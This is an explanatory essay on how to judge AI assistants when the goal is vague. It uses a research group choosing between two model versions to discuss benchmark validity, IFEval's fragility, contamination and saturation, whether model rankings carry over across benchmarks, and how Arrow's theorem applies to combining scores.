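# Judging the value of AI outputs when the objective is poorly defined

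## What a poorly defined objective is

An objective is poorly defined when there is no agreed test of whether one output is better than another. Some tasks do have a test. For example, a computer can check whether a list is sorted correctly or a formal proof is valid. Much of what people want from AI systems has no such test. One research plan can be better than another even though nobody can state a rule that decides between them. People judge these outputs anyway, using substitutes such as scores on fixed sets of tasks, side-by-side comparisons, written criteria and expert opinion.

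Suppose a research group of a dozen people uses an AI assistant to summarise papers, write code, check arguments and suggest what to try next. The group now has a new version, B, and must decide whether it is better than the old version, A. The group's only stated aim for the assistant is "help us do good work". Everyone agrees with this aim, but it does not settle any comparison. The group also cannot put off the choice until it feels sure, because keeping A is also a choice. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) calls this "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging.

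### What the assistant is

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, with a number for the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build it, starting with pre-training. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for each word that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the connections to make the right word more probable. After weeks or months of this, on billions or trillions of examples, the model continues text very well, but developers have not yet trained it to be useful to a research group.

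In post-training, reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it receives a higher score, called the reward. For arithmetic and code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer. For a research plan, the reward has to come from somebody's preferences, directly or indirectly. The difficulty of defining "better" is therefore already present during training, before anyone judges the trained model's outputs.

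Developers use evaluation, which does not itself change the model, to decide whether to train further and which version to release. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. The tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, think the results can err in either direction, because benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, unlike "help us do good work".

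### Ill-defined, ill-structured and wicked

Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, call a task ill-defined when its goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or inherently subjective, so that judging success requires interpretation instead of a fixed standard. Even fairly technical tasks can be ill-defined. One of their examples is turning a written description into a diagram of who sends which message to whom, since a single description allows several valid diagrams.

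The idea is much older than language models. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The others concern whether the solver can represent the problem, its possible moves and the relevant laws of nature with a practical amount of computation. An architect designing a house starts with almost none of this. The client mentions the family's size and a budget. Some other requirements never surface, and the rest surface only as the work goes on, as when thinking about the heating brings to mind the coldest night of the year.

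Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He argued that even chess is well structured only for an idealised player with unlimited computing power, and that it is only a slight exaggeration to say that all problems are ill structured and people have formalised some of them. He saw no reason why a machine could not work as the architect does, on one small, well-structured piece at a time.

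Rittel and Webber were more pessimistic in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that social policy involves "wicked" problems that nobody can describe definitively, and that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good. Simon's architect mostly lacks information and computing power, and more of either would help, but more information would not give Rittel and Webber's planners a public good that everyone accepts.

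### Four situations under one name

The research group could be in any of four situations, or in all of them at once.

A poorly defined objective may include a standard that nobody has stated. For example, every member of a group may want an assistant to cite only papers that exist, but nobody wrote this down because it seemed obvious. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) measured how often models meet such requirements without being told. It collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), tested instructions that stated some and omitted others, and checked the outputs against each requirement. In 41.1% of cases, models met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so far more often for requirements about format (70.7%) than for conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather.

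Their result on updates applies directly to A and B. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. The models are old now, but the problem is general. B can improve on everything the group wrote down and still lose a habit that nobody thought to mention. Writing everything down only partly solves this, because performance dropped by as much as 19% as the instructions grew longer.

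An objective can also be poorly defined because the group has several standards and no agreed weights. B suggests more original ideas than A but also makes more mistakes. Everyone cares about both, and nobody can say how many mistakes an original idea is worth. Zhou and Shbita had this problem with their diagrams. By adjusting the instructions, they raised the score for logic from 67.71 to 80.58 for one model and from 58.90 to 73.90 for another. But the overall score, which gave every criterion equal weight, went down, probably because the diagrams had become less complete. The diagrams got better if logic is given enough weight, but the task doesn't specify how much weight it should get.

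A single researcher can be torn between originality and accuracy. A group has a different problem when its members each have a settled view of what good work is and those views conflict. One member may think good work means theorems that explain something, while another thinks it means tools other people use. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, studied words of this kind, including "art" and "democracy", and argued that their proper use inevitably leads to endless disputes, which respectable arguments sustain but no argument can resolve. People use such a word to praise an achievement with several parts, but they disagree about which parts matter most. What counts as achieving it can also change unpredictably with circumstances, and each side knows that the others contest its use of the word.

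Gallie's model was an imaginary championship, without points or judges, in a game something like skittles. One team concentrates on speed, others on direction or swerve, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely believe it plays the game best. Gallie argued that the teams compete for one title if they all derive their styles from an exemplar whose play everyone accepts as the way to play. This answers the objection that the supporters are confusing several games, and that a separate word for each would end the quarrel. The research group can check whether its members share such an exemplar. If they all admire the same earlier paper, one for the theorem and another for the software that came with it, they are arguing about one thing. If they share no exemplar, they may be using "good work" to mean two different things, and could say so.

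Finally, the value of an output may depend on uses that nobody knows yet. B proposes an unusual lemma (an auxiliary result in mathematics) whose value depends on whether somebody needs it in five years. The members might agree completely about their standards and still be unable to judge it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, made the same point in a talk about delegating open-ended thinking. Someone choosing which charitable causes to support may wait ten years or longer for the outcome, and even then has to interpret it.

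These situations call for different remedies. If the standard is unspoken, asking people brings it out. If standards compete, the group needs to decide how to weight them or find a way to judge without weights. If members disagree about what good work is, they need a procedure they will all accept, perhaps a vote, because more facts about the outputs will not settle the dispute. If the outputs' uses are unknown, the group needs to wait or forecast them. A group that mistakes a dispute for an unspoken standard will keep sending out questionnaires and getting conflicting answers.

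### A target V and a proxy measure M

Let X be the set of outputs that the assistant could give to a request. The target, V, is what the evaluator cares about, whether or not anyone can state it, and V(x) is the value of output x. A proxy measure, M, is something observable that the evaluator scores in place of V, such as the number of tests a program passes or a colleague's mark out of ten. If the standard is unspoken or the output's use is unknown, V exists but nobody has access to it. If there are no agreed weights, V is only partly defined. If people dispute the standard, each member of the group has their own V, and the group has none until it settles on a way to combine them.

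Every use of M rests on the assumption that M(x) > M(y) is evidence that V(x) > V(y). Sometimes it is poor evidence. Zhou and Shbita tried out IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions about format, on a trivial program that ignored the request and always printed the same few letters. It scored 17.55. GPT-2, a real if very early language model, had scored 19.72. (Once someone trains a system to raise M, the link to V tends to weaken further, an observation known as Goodhart's law.)

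V can have more or less structure. It has the most when it is a number, which shows how much better x is than y and can be averaged. A full ranking doesn't show how much better one output is, but for any two outputs, x is at least as good as y or the reverse. A partial ranking orders only some pairs.

Partial rankings sound feeble, and yet they can decide a good deal. Suppose that the group marks outputs out of ten for accuracy and for originality. An answer from A gets 9 and 5, an answer from B gets 6 and 8, and an answer from some discarded version C gets 5 and 4. A's answer beats C's on both criteria, and so does B's. One output dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The overall difference between two such outputs x and y, with k criteria v₁ to vₖ and positive weights w₁ to wₖ, is

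w₁(v₁(x) − v₁(y)) + … + wₖ(vₖ(x) − vₖ(y)).

If x dominates y, no term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so x has the higher total whatever the weights are, and people don't need to agree on them. The ranking of the answers from A and B, however, depends on the weights. With weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on originality, A's answer totals 5 + 4w and B's totals 8 − 2w, so A's total is higher exactly when w is above one half.

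Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. The answers from A and B are both maximal, but neither is optimal. The group can reasonably take either, and has no reason to take C's. Sen adds that a gap in a ranking may be tentative, meaning that more information or thought would close it, or may remain after people have reasoned as far as they can.

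Dominance holds only for the criteria on the list, so an unstated criterion can overturn it. It also becomes rarer as the list grows. If k criteria were statistically independent and ties never happened, one of two randomly chosen outputs would dominate the other with probability 2^(1−k), which is 1 in 2 for two criteria, 1 in 16 for five and 1 in 512 for ten. Real criteria are often positively correlated, so dominance is usually more common than this.

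The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the standard argument that two answers can be unranked without being tied. Correcting one wrong date in A's answer makes it slightly better. If the two answers had been exactly equal, the corrected one would now be better than B's, but the group may well not think it is. Some philosophers reply that one answer really is better and people merely fail to see which. Others reply that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". An evaluator need not settle this debate to see that a form requiring one mark out of ten for each answer will rank the answers or record a tie, even where the judges had no such view.

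### Judging outputs, judging systems

So far V has applied to single outputs, but the group is choosing between versions, each of which produces many outputs. Yang and colleagues point out that a person chatting with a model is content with one satisfactory response, while a developer needs instructions that work across many situations. To compare versions, the group has to choose a set of requests and a way to summarise the results, and the choice of summary can change which version comes out ahead. Suppose B does slightly better than A on nine requests out of ten, but on the tenth invents a result that wastes a month of somebody's work. B wins 90% of the comparisons, but A may well have the higher average. Calculating an average requires numbers, which a ranking of outputs does not provide.

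Recognising quality is also a separate ability from defining it. A reader can see that an explanation is clear without having a theory of clarity. Developers rely on this all the time. Yang and colleagues describe how developers write a first set of instructions, notice a wrong output, and only then state the requirement it broke. This method can miss failures that are rare or hard to spot. Quality can also be well defined but hard to recognise. "Best move" in chess has an exact definition, as Simon noted, but a player who cannot compute it has to use an approximate score, an M in place of a well-defined V.

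Sometimes people can neither define a good answer nor tell on sight which of two answers is better. Stuhlmüller gives the example of someone wondering whether to have laser eye surgery who gets two plausible answers, one for and one against. He proposed breaking the question into smaller ones, such as which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions, until the person reaches questions whose answers they can check.

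## How a benchmark stands in for a vague ability

A benchmark replaces a question that nobody can settle, such as whether B reasons better than A, with hundreds or thousands of small questions whose answers a program can usually check. Suppose B's developer announces that B scores 74% on a "reasoning" benchmark and A scores 70%. Whether this gives the research group a reason to switch depends on how the benchmark's designers turned "reasoning" into a score, and on whether the scores predict performance on work that isn't on the test.

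### From a word to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how a benchmark comes to represent an ability. Designers start with a phenomenon, the ability they want to measure. They choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the answers, then use the scores to make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. The claim might be that a high-scoring model "reasons well". Construct validity is the degree to which the scores support the claim. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

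A term like "harmlessness" has many definitions, and a benchmark has to pick one. If the designers took "reasoning" to mean solving word problems and the research group takes it to mean finding the flaw in an argument, the score may accurately measure a different ability from the one the group means.

A benchmark's task can also require abilities other than the one it is said to measure. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model can set up a problem correctly and still get it wrong through a multiplication error. Or the task may cover only a small part of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

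A benchmark average can rise without showing which problems a model has become better at solving. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) describes a small open model whose average on 30 AIME questions climbed steadily during reinforcement learning. Noukhovitch sorted the questions by how often the model had solved them before this training, and found that most of the gain came from the model becoming more reliable on questions it could already solve some of the time. Most of the questions it had failed in all 32 attempts were still at zero when training ended. The added reliability is useful, but it is not what most people mean by "better at mathematics".

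Finally, people can claim that a benchmark measures more than its tasks do. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, and doubt it only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. They take their definition of a benchmark from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others, who argued in 2021 against benchmarks of "general" ability. Any benchmark is a finite set of tasks that somebody chose, so it leaves out some of the tasks that a general ability would cover.

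### How common the faults are

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

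Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the tasks came entirely from datasets that happened to be available (convenience sampling), and for another 27.0% they did in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

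Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, readers can't tell whether B's four-point lead could be due to chance. If the benchmark has 500 questions and the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. Two equally good models would then differ by four points or more about one time in six. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces this uncertainty.

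These percentages are rough. When the team reviewed 46 of the papers twice, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a definition is "contested" also requires judgement, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, the share without statistical tests is so large that moderate coding errors would not change the overall finding.

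In eight recommendations, Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the phenomenon, measure only that, draw a representative sample of tasks, state the limits of any dataset they reuse, check whether models have already seen the questions, test differences statistically, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. A user can do the error analysis without the designers. If B's wrong answers turn out to be sound arguments in the wrong format, the score partly measures formatting. Defining the phenomenon is harder when the ability is "help us do good work". For terms without an agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what the term excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning, but this doesn't establish what the term includes.

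### The case of IFEval

IFEval tests whether models follow instructions. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a maximum number of words, and software checks whether each answer complies. The program that always prints the same letters scored within about two points of GPT-2 because, as Zhou and Shbita explain, it met constraints such as length and letter frequency, which do not depend on content. If a prompt asked for an essay on sleep, an answer that kept to the word limit would pass even if it never mentioned sleep. The score is a valid check on format, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of how well a model does what people ask.

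GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model in 2025, scored 95.9% on IFEval. To test whether such scores depend on the exact prompts, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, expanded each of the 541 test cases into ten related prompts. Some only rephrased the request. Others changed the constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or added a compatible instruction. A model got credit for a test case only if it passed all ten. Scored this way, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell 61.8% below its IFEval accuracy, and GPT-5 fell 18.3% below, to about 78%.

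Zhou and Shbita cite the 61.8% as the amount by which IFEval scores can drop when prompts are reworded, but the figure also includes the effect of a stricter rule. A model has to pass all ten prompts instead of one, which is harder even if the wording makes no difference. A model that passed each prompt with probability 0.959, independently of the others, would pass all ten with probability 0.959¹⁰, or about 0.66. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain test cases.

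A pilot experiment by Dong and colleagues better isolates the effect of changing the prompts. They took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied only the limit, combining "at least", "at most" and "around" with numbers from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. For the model they tested, Qwen3-8B, a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of the answers fail. Requiring models to pass all ten also changed their ranking. Gemma-3-IT-27B came 17th on IFEval and 7th under this stricter rule. A group that sends its assistant similar requests every day may care more about the stricter ranking.

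The fragility arises partly because developers train models on material similar to the tests. Zhou and Shbita mention a public training dataset with the same structure as IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models strongly overfit the small set of constraints in the usual tests, meaning they had learned those constraints better than the general skill of following constraints.

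### The hidden challenge problem

Even if designers fixed all of this, the research group would still want to know how a score on somebody else's tasks relates to its own work. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, treats this as the central difficulty of reinforcement learning research. He starts by asking why researchers still make heavy use of variants of PPO, a training algorithm from around 2016, after a decade of papers proposing alternatives, usually with benchmark results in which the new algorithm wins.

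Vinitsky thinks that better algorithms exist but nobody can tell which they are. Hardly anyone cares about Atari games or GSM8K for their own sake. People care about results on them because of an unspoken promise that the results will transfer to some other, unspecified problem, which he calls the "hidden challenge problem". Standard benchmarks are very weak evidence of how a method will do on that problem, and readers have no time to rerun thousands of papers on other tasks, so they take the idea from a paper and ignore its numbers. People still use PPO because it has already worked in games, robotics and language models, and they expect it to work on the next problem. Other techniques have become standard after contributing to some striking success, though Vinitsky adds that they may well hurt performance on the next problem.

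PPO may also persist because the alternatives are no better, or not better by enough to justify switching. But Vinitsky's point about evidence holds either way. A benchmark result is useful to a user only if it transfers, and papers rarely give reason to think it does. "Help us do good work" is a hidden challenge problem because the group cannot tell B's developer which lemmas it will need next year.

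Vinitsky thinks computer vision was luckier than reinforcement learning in its main benchmark, ImageNet, in which a program has to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The task was interesting in itself and resembled many other things people wanted to do with images. He doubts that reinforcement learning will find an equivalent, because its purpose is to solve problems of every sort. He instead proposes testing on "a tremendous number of benchmarks" and keeping changes that improve on the previous best under some ranking rule.

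### Why rankings may survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, is more hopeful about how far benchmark results transfer. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) explains the phrase. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test questions secret. They put them on the internet and competed on them for years, and the field still advanced. Hardt accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, but he argues that the ranking of the models does. The ranking is enough for deciding which method to build on, which would explain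 how benchmarks with misleading scores could still drive progress.

The most direct test is *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024). Its dataset is the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 examples for each of 1,000 classes, but differs in most other ways. The classes were arbitrary and did not overlap with ImageNet's. Software chose pictures from the web by their captions, and no person checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained six well-known neural network designs on the dataset from scratch, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). To avoid steering the results towards the order they expected, they fixed in advance which settings they could adjust and gave every design the same budget.

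The best accuracy fell from about 85% on ImageNet to about 50% on ImageNot, but the six designs ranked in the same order on both. A straight line fitted the pairs of accuracies almost perfectly (adjusted R² of 0.98), so the relative sizes of the improvements also carried over.

Salaudeen and Hardt give a simple illustration of how this can happen. Imagine two copies of a benchmark, one with more random labels than the other. If a fraction r of the labels in a 1,000-class test is random, a model with true accuracy a will score about

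(1 − r)a + r/1000.

With r = 0.4, a model at 85% drops to 51% and a model at 60% drops to 36%. The order can't change because the expression always rises with a, even though the scores look like the results of two different tests. This holds only if label errors affect all models alike.

The closer A and B are in quality, the less this should reassure the group. The six designs were milestones from a decade of rapid progress, and any sensible test of image recognition should rank AlexNet last. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny images, the top two swapped places, though the difference between them was within the margin of error. The gap between two successive versions of an assistant is more like the gap between those two designs than the gap between AlexNet and ConvNeXt.

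Larger sets of models give less tidy but still good results. *SHELF* (2026) compares 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, on a synthetic benchmark of library records. For identifying subjects, the benchmark's ranking of an earlier, smaller set of models had correlated at 0.877 and 0.777 with their rankings on two collections of real material. The researchers set a pass mark of 0.6 for the correlation before running three other forms of the task, and all four forms passed against both collections.

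### Language models and unequal preparation

Hardt does not think that the stability of the ImageNet years extends to language models. Everyone using ImageNet trained on the same pictures, but language models train on huge collections of text that differ between developers, and outsiders seldom know what is in them. One model may have trained on far more material resembling the test than another. Hardt compares them to a weaker student who crammed and a stronger one who did not. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such differences may explain why one family of models appears better than another.

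*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured how far the order of models carries over from one benchmark to another. It ran 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. For two benchmarks, τ is the number of model pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. The share of pairs in the same order is easier to interpret, and equals (τ + 1)/2 (*Signal and Noise*, 2025).

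For the models as released, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, agreed least with the other benchmarks, with an average τ of 0.23, or about 62% agreement. Sharing a subject did not raise agreement much. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of only 0.55.

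The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs, and NQ-Open's rose to 0.74. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar convergence between GSM8K and MathQA, using a method that needs no separate training set. Unequal preparation therefore seems to account for much of the disagreement.

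The adjusted ranking, however, measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, or how well it does after all the models have had the same preparation. It suits a group that plans to train its chosen model further. A group that will use A or B exactly as released gets only the developer's preparation, so the unadjusted ranking, with its 76% agreement, fits its situation better. The experiment also used fairly small models, of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and mostly multiple-choice questions, and agreement among multiple-choice tests is weak evidence about research plans.

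### Whether very many benchmarks would be enough

These results bear on Vinitsky's proposal. Let d be B's true advantage over A on the hidden challenge problem. On benchmark j, B's measured advantage is

d + s + eⱼ,

where eⱼ is peculiar to that benchmark and s is a distortion that all the benchmarks share. Averaging over n benchmarks with independent eⱼ shrinks the variance of that part in proportion to 1/n. With enough benchmarks it practically disappears. The average then settles on d + s, and no number of further benchmarks of the same type will separate the two.

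Benchmarks are likely to share a distortion, because developers train on the same kind of easily graded tasks that benchmarks favour. If B's developer put a lot of effort into checkable problems and none into judging research directions, B could beat A on a thousand benchmarks and be no better at suggesting what to try next. Vinitsky concedes that his benchmarks would still be proxies that may not matter for the unstated problem. He also notes that comparisons can take many runs. In reinforcement learning, even 50 repetitions of an experiment with different random seeds can be too few to establish that one algorithm beats another. Faster simulations help, but they favour algorithms that were limited by simulation speed.

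The size of s depends on why benchmark scores rise together, even across different subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Companies may be working on many domains separately, for instance by obtaining training data for each, in which case scores rise together only because the companies improve everything they test. Or there may be an underlying general ability, something like IQ in people. If the second explanation is right, the group can infer quite a lot from success on many benchmarks about a domain that no developer has worked on, but if the first is right, it can infer little.

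There is some evidence for the second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, keeps a set of puzzles from a game it has not disclosed. AI systems have improved at these puzzles, although developers are unlikely to have trained on that game. Systems also do nearly as well on large programming tasks in little-used languages as in common ones. But both cases involve tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI considers it less clear how far improvement extends to tasks that are harder to verify, which make up most of the research group's work. With very many benchmarks, the group could be confident that B is better at benchmark-like tasks, but it would still need an assumption about s to conclude that B is better at the group's own work. The group can rely less on that assumption by trying both versions on a sample of its past requests, if it can find a way to judge the answers.

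### Contamination and saturation

Benchmarks also become less reliable over time. Contamination happens when test questions, or close variants of them, get into the training data, so that a score partly reflects memory. Bean and colleagues note that scores on GSM8K fell significantly when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind. Users generally cannot check for contamination. Zhang et al., in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, found that only 9 of 30 models came with published overlap figures or with training data that outsiders could search.

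In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on the practice questions that accompany several benchmarks, and compared the result with training directly on the test questions. The models trained on practice questions scored almost as well, even though training on the test itself should give a large and unfair advantage. The researchers conclude that these benchmarks cannot reliably distinguish further progress.

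A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. If models A and B both score 96% on a test, one may still be far ahead on harder work. Saturation has begun to affect measures that researchers designed to last. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracked the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In August 2026 Epoch AI described that measure as saturated.

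Worn-out benchmarks are becoming harder to replace. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) says that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. The speakers in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* disagree about how bad this is. One suggests that benchmarks now explain less of what people want to know. The other answers that early models could do so little that there was little to measure, and that benchmarks may now provide more information than ever while answering a smaller share of people's questions.

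## Combining many scores into one ranking

Suppose the research group finds three tests that it trusts. Assistant A scores 90, 60 and 60 on them, and B scores 70, 70 and 67. A has the higher average, 70 to 69. B has the higher geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together), about 69.0 to 68.7, and scores higher on two of the three tests. Which assistant ranks first therefore depends on how the group combines the scores.

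Each rule contains a value judgement. Averaging counts a point the same on every test and at every level, so A's 20-point lead on the first test outweighs the 17 points it loses on the other two. The geometric mean counts equal percentage changes equally, so going from 60 to 66 is worth as much as going from 90 to 99. This suits a group that thinks strength in one area does not make up well for weakness in another. Counting wins ignores how large each win is.

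Even the way the group records the results can matter. As error rates, A's results are 10, 40 and 40, and B's are 30, 30 and 33. The geometric means of the errors are about 25.2 for A and 31.0 for B, so A is now ahead, although no answer has changed. The ordinary average gives the same winner either way, but it depends on the weights. If the first test has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, A leads when

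20w > 8.5(1 − w),

or when w is above about 0.30. Equal weighting sets w at 0.33, so a group that cared only slightly less about the first test would choose B.

### Arrow's theorem

Counting wins avoids questions of scale because it uses only the order of the scores. But with three or more assistants, it can fail to produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark's questions on formal logic, with accuracy, speed and brevity as the three measures. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model beats one of the others by two measures to one and loses to the other, so the wins form a cycle. The paper's search through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's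 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to counting wins. He considered rules that turn several people's rankings of the same options into one overall ranking, and proposed four conditions:

- The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone ranks x above y, the overall ranking has x above y.
- The overall order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where anyone places a third option (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
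- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the overall preference.

If there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all four.

### Criteria in place of voters

*Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) applies the theorem to criteria for choosing between scientific theories. It starts from five criteria listed by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn argued that two scientists can accept all five and still rationally choose different theories because they weight the criteria differently, and that there is no neutral algorithm for the choice.

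Okasha's version replaces the voters with criteria, each of which gives a ranking of the theories. Arrow's conditions still look reasonable. For example, a theory that is better on all five criteria should rank higher, and simplicity alone should not override the other four. But when there are three or more theories, no rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Kuhn's complaint was nearly the opposite, that there are too many acceptable rules and no way to choose between them.

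Okasha prefers a solution based on Amartya Sen's observation that Arrow's rules receive little information. A ranking doesn't show how far apart two options are, or whether a gap on one criterion is larger than a gap on another. Replacing rankings with numbers helps only if the rule can also compare those numbers across criteria. Averaging test scores avoids Arrow's theorem by treating a point on one test as equivalent to a point on another. If every criterion has a natural zero and no negative values, comparing percentage changes is enough, and the geometric mean relies on this. But in the error-rate example, the winner depends on whether zero means "no correct answers" or "no errors", and both are natural zeros.

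Some scientific methods have the richer information. Bayesian statisticians rank theories by multiplying a theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Both numbers are meaningful as they stand, so the theorem does not apply. Okasha doubts that anyone can measure fruitfulness so precisely. He also accepts that many rules satisfy the conditions once richer information is available, which leads back to Kuhn's problem. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a less demanding input, verdicts in words that mean the same thing for every criterion. The research group could grade answers as "good", "fair" or "poor" on both originality and accuracy. It would then have to agree that "good" originality is worth as much as "good" accuracy, which is much of what it could not agree on before.

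Another way out is to drop the condition that the rule must handle every possible set of rankings. Okasha thinks this is unpromising for scientific theories, but Gordienko and colleagues find that it often works for benchmarks, because the measures are related. Suppose the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps by size, so that scores on each measure are best at one point and get steadily worse on either side. If the number of measures is odd, comparing each pair of models by which does better on most measures then always gives a consistent ranking. In their data, three measures of accuracy gave a consistent ranking every time, while one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so in 80.84% of cases. The method therefore works less well when there is a real trade-off to settle than when the measures nearly duplicate one another.

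### Diversity and stability

Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task. This always yields a ranking, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding another model can change how two models rank against each other. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks. Three models rank P, Q, R on four tasks, Q, R, P on three, and R, P, Q on two. P and Q each have ten pairwise wins, and R has seven. The example then adds a model S that does worse than Q on every task but beats P on three. Q gains nine wins and P gains six, which breaks their tie and puts Q ahead by 19 to 16 (the paper prints 17 for P, but the rankings give 16).

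A defender of win rates could argue that S is somewhat relevant, because its position on the three tasks where it beats P suggests that Q's lead over P is large. But this evidence depends on which other models are on the list. Zhang and Hardt found that in HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, adding the weaker 80% of models changed the order among the top 20%.

Averages have a similar weakness. Random labels shrink the gaps on a test without changing the order, as in the example of two copies of one benchmark. If a fraction r of the answer key to the research group's first test were random, A's lead on it would fall from 20 points to 20(1 − r). Once r passed 0.15, that lead would drop below 17 points, giving B the higher average, although A would still win the first test and lose the other two.

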